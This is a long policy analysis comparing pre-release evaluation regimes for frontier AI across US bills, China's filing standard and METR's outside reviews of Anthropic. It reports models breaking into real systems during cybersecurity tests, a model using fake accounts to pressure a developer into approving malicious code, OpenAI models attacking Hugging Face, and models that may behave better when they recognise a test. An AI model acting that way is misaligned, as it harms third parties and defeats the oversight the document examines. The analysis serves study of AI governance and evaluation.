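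According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and took no further action. The idea survives in a long 2026 draft bill on many AI subjects from the office of Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator. The draft's title on AI risk has the same headings as the 2025 bill for the duty to participate and the evaluation program.

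### Review by the National Security Agency

When President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing in June 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called it a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth" (Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On September 18, he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). The agency would evaluate whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

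That list is broader than the one in Trump's order, whose benchmarks cover only hacking. The NSA is an obvious choice to test a model's hacking ability, but it would need help from biologists elsewhere in government to judge a model's advice on growing a pathogen. Mills reports that developers would have to give the agency access, but mentions no passing standard and no power for the agency to block a model.

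Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has written a similar bill with a more detailed procedure. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center a model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. The bill defines frontier models by their abilities rather than by compute, and covers those that perform very well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop the tests used to decide which abilities count. Its members would come from several agencies and from outside government, including experts who work with AI developers.

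If Larkfield planned a release for June 22, it would have to provide access by June 1. If the NSA found by June 15 that the model could break into a copy of a power company's network, it would send Larkfield guidance on reducing the danger. That guidance is "voluntary" under the bill, so Larkfield could release the model unchanged on June 22.

The three weeks of early access could still be useful without a veto. Warner's bill would let companies that run critical infrastructure test a new model against their own systems in a secure environment before the public gets it. The power company could then repair its network even if Larkfield did nothing. Early access helps much more with cyberattacks than with biological weapons, because a population cannot be vaccinated against a new virus in three weeks.

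A developer that released a model without going through the NSA would owe at least $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in S. 2938. It would first get seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. If it did not, the fine would continue until it took the model off the market or obtained the NSA's guidance. The bill sets no deadline for the NSA to issue that guidance. The bill also needs updating because it directs the agency to use computing resources provided under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

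### Powers to block or shut down a model

A proposal under negotiation in the Senate would go further. It was written by John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters learned the terms from aides and others close to the talks. According to the summary in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

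The same draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A duty to have a goal is weaker than a duty to take reasonable care, since a company could argue that it sincerely tried. The strength of the duty will therefore depend largely on the bill's final wording.

The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models, but Cruz has spoken of a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

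Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, is not part of those talks and released her own principles on October 7. Under them, NIST would set safety standards, the government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. This would still be a compliance audit, but Larkfield could not pass it by promising less, because NIST would set the standards.

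A committee aide suggested to Roll Call that government experts could test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers could study whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This division is sensible because weapons tests may require classified knowledge, while much of the expertise on deceptive models is outside government. Cantwell's principles do not specify what would happen to a model that failed. The aide said that enforcement would be worked out in later discussions and could include civil or criminal penalties.

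Another outline, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level, and would put independent examiners inside AI laboratories. It compares the scale to the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biology laboratories. The comparison works well for safeguards, since a more dangerous model should have better protection. But AI hazards are harder to measure than the amount of plutonium in a building, because a model's abilities may change when a customer connects it to a new tool.

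The AI Kill Switch Act deals with models that have already become dangerous. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's role in the attack on Hugging Face became public. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to do so in certain emergencies, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

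Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company without a working kill switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

A kill switch is useful only if someone notices the problem in time to use it. If California's account of the Hugging Face attack is right, OpenAI noticed too late for a shutdown order to have helped. A kill switch also cannot shut down copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The bill may conflict with the FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, which would reserve emergency restrictions of this kind for the Commerce Department. If Congress passed both, it would have to specify which department was in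 charge.

### OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft

In 2023 OpenAI argued for licensing the most powerful models, but its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law proposes weaker requirements. Evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement, would become mandatory. CAISI could not block a release, however, and the requirement would lapse if it had not finished by a deadline.

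The main objections concern CAISI's capacity and independence, and Khan (2026) raises them in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the think tank Institute for Security + Technology. An office with a budget of $10 million a year may have trouble testing several frontier models at once. If three companies submitted models in the same week, the deadline could pass before the testers had looked at all of them, even though each company had followed the law. A White House that wanted to help a company could also cause the office to miss the deadline by leaving it short of staff.

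OpenAI can reply that a deadline stops officials from blocking a model by never finishing the test, which S. 2938 would allow. But the deadline does not have to favor the developer so much. The countdown could start only once the developer has provided full access, and CAISI could get one short extension if it has found evidence of a serious danger. If the deadline still passed, the law could require the developer to tell customers that the government had not completed its evaluation.

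On October 16, Politico published a leaked, confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and it would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

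The advocates have a strong case for licensing evaluators. Without it, no official could remove a careless evaluator from the market, and a developer could choose the most lenient one. ARI's position is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's. It argues that the government should do the checking at first, because an independent private market does not yet exist, and should hand the work to approved private assessors only gradually. Officials would keep the power to act if the assessors failed.

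Requiring a court order is easier to defend. Anthropic had a commercial reason to want a judge involved, because in June it had lost 18 days of sales of its most powerful general model over a letter that no judge had reviewed. A federal judge can also issue a temporary restraining order within a day and examine classified evidence in private.

The difficulty with Anthropic's draft is the standard of proof. Suppose government testers find on Monday that Larkfield's model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and Larkfield plans to release it on Friday. The testers have no evidence that any particular person intends to make one. A judge might reasonably find the risk serious but not imminent, and the model would go on sale. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict the model first and defend the decision afterward. The choice between the two is partly about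 whether a mistake made while the evidence is in dispute harms the public, as under Anthropic's draft, or the developer, as under the FRONTIER Act. A court could keep its role under a lower standard, such as a substantial risk of catastrophe if the model were released.

| Proposal | Who tests before release | Who could stop a model | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Nobody on safety grounds; release is illegal if the developer does not take part | Public bill |
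| American AI Security Act | NSA | No veto reported | Introduced bill |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | NSA | Nobody on safety grounds; developers must give 21 days' access | Public bill |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Undecided | Federal government, subject to court challenge | None published by mid-September |
| Cantwell's principles | Government and outside groups | Undecided | Principles only |
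| AI Kill Switch Act | No test reported | Homeland Security, in an emergency | Introduced bill |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, until a deadline | Nobody | Public policy paper |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a license | A court, at the government's request | Confidential until Politico published it |

Any of these bills that Congress has introduced but not passed will expire in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

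### The argument over approval before release

None of the published bill texts would require a developer to obtain a judgement that its model is safe before releasing it. Governments require this for new drugs and passenger aircraft, and the argument for treating frontier models the same way is that some harms, such as deaths in an epidemic, cannot be undone by fining the developer afterwards. Developers also have too little commercial reason to delay a release, because most of the people at risk are not their customers.

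The most common objection is that holding back a model delays the medical research or software repairs people would have used it for, while foreign competitors may not have to wait. Whether a review is worth the delay depends heavily on the size of the risk. As a rough example, suppose a 30-day review costs society $500 million in lost benefits, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the review would catch half of the models that would otherwise cause one. The review is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, because 0.001 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $500 million. People who put the chance at 1% will therefore support a review that people who put it at 0.001% consider a waste.

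No test can settle that disagreement today, but a law can limit the harm from getting it wrong. It could require approval only for models that show a particular dangerous ability in early tests, exempt minor updates, and give officials a firm deadline. Trusted defenders could use a model during the review, as some organizations did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

A more serious problem is that the science of testing models is weak. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would produce no successes in about 5% of such tests. At that rate, about 300 of every 100,000 attempts by malicious users would succeed. Attackers may also be more skilled than the testers or find a method that nobody had thought of. An official certificate based on such a test could make customers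 and the developer less careful.

This objection is stronger against certifying a model as safe than against blocking one that fails. If no attempts to get dangerous help from a model succeed, that is weak evidence that it is safe, but 60 successes in 100 attempts are strong evidence that a model is dangerous. A government can therefore justify blocking the second model without promising that the first is harmless. It would still need to check that the help was accurate and went beyond what people could find in a library.

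Opponents also fear that an administration would use approval to punish companies it disliked or extract unrelated favors. The June export controls on Anthropic's models, which Commerce lifted without publishing a standard, show that this concern is realistic. Anthropic says the controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call.

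But the lack of an approval law did not protect Anthropic, because the administration restricted those models without one. A statute could protect companies better by requiring a published standard, written reasons, a quick appeal and reports to legislators. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive every emergency order and a report twice a year on how officials had used the power, according to the *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. These limits would work only if officials could not avoid them by using export controls.

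A narrow approval rule would be justified for models that can give an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon, because that harm is the hardest to reverse and a bad test result is the easiest to interpret. For hacking, early access of the kind Warner proposes may achieve much of the benefit, since defenders can use the time to repair their systems. Neither rule would prevent damage that a model causes before its developer tries to release it. S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, which would not include the internal evaluation during which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. To prevent a similar attack, a law would have to require secure test environments and checks before risky internal experiments.

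## China: tests that a service must pass before release

In China, a public chatbot normally has to pass an official review before it launches. The company first tests its model against a national standard with numerical pass marks, which the US and EU laws lack. Internet regulators then test the model themselves and issue a filing number if they are satisfied. More than 1,200 services have received one. The standard mostly covers the content of a model's answers, including political content, and does not test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control.

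### Which services must file

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This category includes all typical public chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

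The measures exempt organizations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public, so coverage depends on whether a service is public rather than on computing power. A Chinese company would not have to file an internal research model like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Apple completed a filing in November 2026 to offer its AI features on tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

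An app that only connects to a model that already has a filing number goes through a shorter procedure, called registration, with local officials. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the national regulator can have other authorities block it or take other technical measures against it.

### From application to filing number

The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* sets out the steps for companies. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier sections, wants to offer its chatbot in Guangzhou. It gets a form from the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and tests its model. It then submits the form with its security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, data-labeling rules, blocked-keyword list and test questions. It also gives officials test accounts, some with its extra content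 filters and some without. US developers may give CAISI similar access.

Provincial officials check the documents and test the model. If they are dissatisfied, they tell Larkfield what to change, and it applies again. Otherwise they pass the case to the national CAC, which repeats both checks. The CAC then issues a filing number or makes Larkfield start a new filing.

The advisory website Tech Jack Solutions estimates that a filing takes three to six months. Sabio (2026) explains in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that preparation can take longer for a foreign company, because the filing may affect where it hosts the model, which Chinese entity runs the service and how it moderates content.

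### The question banks and pass marks

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the first detailed test in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. A company could assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it assessed itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment had to sign the report.

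The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025 and kept the same main pass marks. Its drafting organizations included DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company and Huawei's, so companies that must take the test helped to write it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the text of that standard, lists 31 risks in five groups:

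| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
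| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers, for example on medicine | 20 |

A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 at random for people to check the model's answers, and at least 1,000 for software to do the same. In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines the model's output as the original answer before any other processing, so a company cannot reach 90% by filtering out bad answers before they reach users.

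The company also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. It tests the model on at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health, so a model cannot pass by avoiding politics. NIST's spoiler test had a similar rule.

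Training data must also pass two checks. People review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

Suppose Larkfield's Chinese service gets these results:

| Test | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers checked by people | 85 failures (91.5% acceptable) | 100 failures | Pass |
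| 1,000 answers checked by software | 97 failures (90.3% acceptable) | 100 failures | Pass |
| 300 questions it should refuse | Refuses 279 (93%) | At least 285 refusals | Fail |
| 300 questions it should answer | Refuses 12 (4%) | At most 15 refusals | Pass |

Larkfield passes the main test with 85 failures, since the limit is 100. But it misses the refusal mark by six questions, so it fails overall, because the standard's assessment method requires every part to pass. Larkfield can train the model to refuse more often, but if the model also refuses four more of the questions it should answer, it will fail the last test instead.

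A model can average 90% and still have a serious weakness. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on promoting terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. A separate minimum for each risk would prevent this. The company also writes its own questions, and the standard doesn't specify how difficult they must be.

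### How a recommended standard becomes binding

The State Administration for Market Regulation classes GB/T 45654-2025 as a recommended standard. Its sample sizes and refusal rates appear only in an appendix marked "for reference", but the 90% threshold is in the main text. The Interim Measures require a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" but do not name a standard.

TC260-003 told companies to follow its assessment chapter when they filed and to submit the assessment report. SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, said the document set a clear standard for the assessment required by the measures. The 2025 standard also states that it supports filing, registration and testing. Officials can refuse to issue a number until they are satisfied, so a company that ignores the recommended pass marks risks never launching.

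The measures do not clearly require approval before release. They refer to the filing procedure in an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms, which gives companies ten working days after launch to file. Bit Wise found that officials were nevertheless testing generative models before release, often over several rounds of changes. One lawyer said a company could not really fail, because it could always adjust its model and try again, though some companies might be stuck doing this for a long time.

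Scholars disagree about whether to call this a license. Angela Huyue Zhang, as quoted by Bit Wise, wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan argued that officials treated the process more like licensing. Sheehan's description fits a full filing better, since the company needs the regulator's agreement to launch, while Zhang's fits an app that registers its use of another company's model.

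The official tests can go beyond the standard. Bit Wise found no official information about what the tests covered, although the lawyers agreed that content would be the main concern. Some said that the CAC had outsourced the tests to other agencies. Larkfield could therefore meet the published standard in full and still fail on questions it had never seen.

### What the test measures

CSET describes a 2024 draft of the national standard as focusing primarily on content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The minimum numbers of questions only partly support that description. They add up to 1,130, of which 400 concern socialist core values and 450 concern discrimination. Some risks in the core values group, such as promoting terrorism, would worry almost any government. But the company decides how to divide the other 870 questions, and officials may give politics more weight in their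 own tests. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that CAC teams have concentrated on whether models give appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions.

The 90% mark is much more lenient than the CAC's first proposal, an April 2023 draft of the measures that would have required all training data and output to be true and accurate. Singer and Sheehan call that requirement effectively impossible to meet. Researchers criticized the draft publicly, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version instead required effective measures to improve accuracy.

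Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators may also have relaxed because a chatbot gives each answer to one person. A disapproved answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen therefore threatens the party less than a social media post that millions of people read. That may help explain why regulators tolerate 100 bad answers in 1,000, but the reasoning does not apply to biological weapons, where one correct answer to the wrong person could be enough to cause serious harm.

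The standard's question banks also cannot test how a model behaves during a long task with access to tools. An agent that writes polite, lawful answers might still break into a computer network. The standard requires companies to monitor for malicious inputs and check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change behavior), but it does not require open-ended red-teaming. After an important update, it calls for an in-house reassessment rather than a new official test.

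The measures also do not clearly cover the publication of a model's weights, because they regulate services and not files that people download and run themselves. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai voluntarily delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

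### Frontier risks in plans and voluntary documents

TC260-003 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as models writing malware or helping to create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these. The 2025 national standard, which was developed from TC260-003, omits the passage, so its text covers catastrophic risk less fully than TC260-003 did.

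Officials have since addressed these risks in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a method for grading risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework is not binding but could preview future standards and regulations. TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, under the CAC's guidance. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the new version updates the list of risks and the recommended responses, but the article mentions no new duties for companies.

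President Xi Jinping referred to AI "loss of control" in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* called this his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI, but doubted that it showed concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it. In September, the CAC drew attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the AI safety organization Concordia AI.

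China does not require a frontier test for a filing. Its revised Cybersecurity Law now mentions AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that the clause creates no new binding obligations for developers. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments around the start of 2025. Standards on testing AI agents may come next, since Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that six proposed agent standards are priorities for the next one to two years. The newsletter's title suggests that China has been quicker to make binding rules about AI companions.

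### Filing numbers and model behavior

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepted 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to Singer and Sheehan. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports a total of 988 by the end of June 2026, and the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 by the end of October. From July through October, the CAC accepted about 64 filings a month, as many as in all of 2023. Local offices had also registered 955 apps. Apps that are already online must display the name and number of the model they use, which makes an unfiled service easier to spot.

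These figures do not give a pass rate, because the government publishes only successful filings. Without data on failed filings, it is also hard to study whether the review improves models or mainly selects companies that are good at paperwork.

Tests of Chinese and other models suggest that content rules have not solved the frontier problems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In May 2026, Concordia's own monitoring found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Neither result isolates the effect of filing, but both concern behavior that the national standard does not measure.

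### A clear result on a narrow subject

This is procedurally the clearest pass-or-fail test in force among the systems covered so far. A company knows the published pass marks before it applies, officials check its work, and a failure can delay the launch. The 20 conversations that satisfied Larkfield's auditor in Illinois would be far fewer than the required number of samples. Larkfield also could not lower the 90% mark by rewriting its own safety framework.

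A filing number is better evidence that a service follows state content policy than that it is safe. An accurate answer about Tiananmen could count as a failure, while no separate test checks whether a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The checks on privacy, discrimination and medical accuracy still have value, but they concern everyday harms rather than the catastrophes that US and EU frontier laws address.

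China already has the power to hold services back, but to add frontier tests, it would need people who can run them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both China and the United States, the bodies with authority lack the specialized capacity to evaluate frontier models. A test for weapons assistance would also need a much stricter pass mark than 90%.

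## METR's review of Anthropic as a trial of outside assessment

On October 20, 2026, METR, a California nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published a review of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it found that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. No law required the review, but it is one of the few public examples of the kind of judgement the FRONTIER Act would require from licensed assessors.

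### The question and the access

METR asked whether Anthropic had good grounds for saying that, as of July 15, 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had called the same risk "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The models included Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

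Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be good at causing harm undetected, that its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most of the harm a misaligned model attempted. A catastrophe would therefore require a model capable of covert harm, misalignment that the tests missed, and safeguards that failed.

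For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They read the company's argument and judged whether the evidence in it was good enough.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have put too much trust in the monitoring, which Anthropic's argument partly depends on. Officials in Illinois, who will receive redacted audit reports, may face the same problem.

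### A best guess without much confidence

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Both doubts are compatible with a best guess that the risk was low. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a model from the fictional Larkfield AI is harmless, and a 10% chance that it has a dangerous flaw that no test has found. The assessor's best guess is that the model is harmless, but most people would consider a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw too high to accept.

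METR based its best guess on limits in what the models could do, so the finding may not hold for the next generation. Good safeguards, by contrast, might protect the public from several generations of models. METR published its review three months after the July cutoff, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after that date.

The limits of a model's capabilities are also hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. Using other evidence as well, it judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Writing software is different from secretly causing harm, so the June result does not contradict the October finding. But it shows how much an assessor may have to rely on judgement even when it mainly argues that a model is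 not capable enough to be dangerous.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After the company gave feedback, METR made minor changes to the wording and methodology but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear. However, the public might never learn of a review that a company vetoed, so published reviews are a poor guide to how often companies use a veto.

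### METR's funding and independence

METR relies on donations. As of 2025 it did not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they gave it free model access and computing credits. It therefore had less reason to worry about losing a fee than an auditor paid by the developer, but it still needed developers to give it access.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to decline the work under the standards of financial auditing.

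The point about authority is the strongest because METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything and had no legal right to see the report. The social ties are also a conflict of interest, but they did not stop METR from criticizing the company's evidence. A statute could give an assessor a right of access and require it to keep staff with close personal ties to the developer off the review. The second rule would be hard to follow at first, because many of the people who understand these models know one another.

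### More access and more redactions

Anthropic changed METR's terms of access five days before the October review appeared. It began giving METR staff employee-like access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Six people received this access, along with company hardware and workspace, and Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

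Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information. In November, it used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

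The table compares four of METR's reviews of Anthropic. The first comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the second from METR (2026), and the last from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material | Risk was low |
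| May 2026 | Models automating research | Report and additional private material | Risk was very low, but the report did not establish it |
| October 2026 | Misalignment | Internal report only | Risk was probably low, but the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Models automating research | Private report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

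METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but twice found that Anthropic had not shown it. In the May review, it objected to a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it could have used only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in any key field. An assessor limited to the developer's documents could not have used this additional evidence.

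### Neither kind of certificate

METR could not have signed a compliance certificate in October, because it had Anthropic's account of its safety work but not the underlying records. An auditor would need those records to check whether the company had done what it had promised in its safety framework.

Even with much greater access in November, METR did not determine whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. It thought a crossing was "plausible". A compliance auditor would need a definite answer if a developer had promised extra safeguards above the threshold. The framework could solve this problem by requiring the safeguards whenever an outside assessor cannot rule out a crossing.

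The October review was closer to an adequacy assessment, but METR could not honestly have certified that Anthropic's safeguards were adequate, because it thought the risk was low mostly for other reasons. An assessor under the FRONTIER Act might still have passed the models, since large benefits easily outweigh a low risk. A one-word certificate would then have left out METR's most useful finding, that the low risk depended on the models' limited capabilities. METR could instead have signed a dated expert opinion that included its reasons and doubts.

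Such an opinion would also have covered only one subject. Elsewhere in the Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had not covered its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, according to The Next Web. A reader who took METR's finding as an assessment of the whole company would have missed this.

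In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature. She writes that companies do not make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. She is right about audits of adequacy, and METR's guarded conclusions support her, but a compliance auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Her case for publishing evidence is also strong, because other researchers cannot improve methods they cannot see. The November redactions are a serious obstacle to that work, even if Anthropic had good commercial reasons for them.

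### Tests that reached real systems

Flaws in the test environment can also weaken red-team results as legal evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built all four tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

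Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth case, from January. Anthropic came across this set in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

METR's involvement had therefore helped uncover an incident before METR had assessed anything, because Anthropic had to put its records in order. A law that requires developers to hand over complete test records could have the same effect. The episode also shows why a company's statement that it "found no incidents" is weak evidence that none occurred. After searching old evaluations for agents that had cheated, the US government's testers at NIST warned that their software might have missed some cases. A court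 or regulator should ask which records the company searched, how it searched them, and whether someone confirmed that the test environment was closed.

Developers can also interpret a test too generously. According to a list of criticisms quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" but later retreated from that claim. In its September assessment, the company judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet but not why they carried on. Officials should therefore be able to read the transcripts as well as the developer's summary.

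### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

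A good score is evidence that customers are safer if it comes from better training, but it is little evidence of how models will behave in real use if they have only become better at spotting tests. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its own risk assessment and says that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A developer that offers a clean red-team result as legal proof should therefore have to show that the result holds when testers make the scenario look more realistic.

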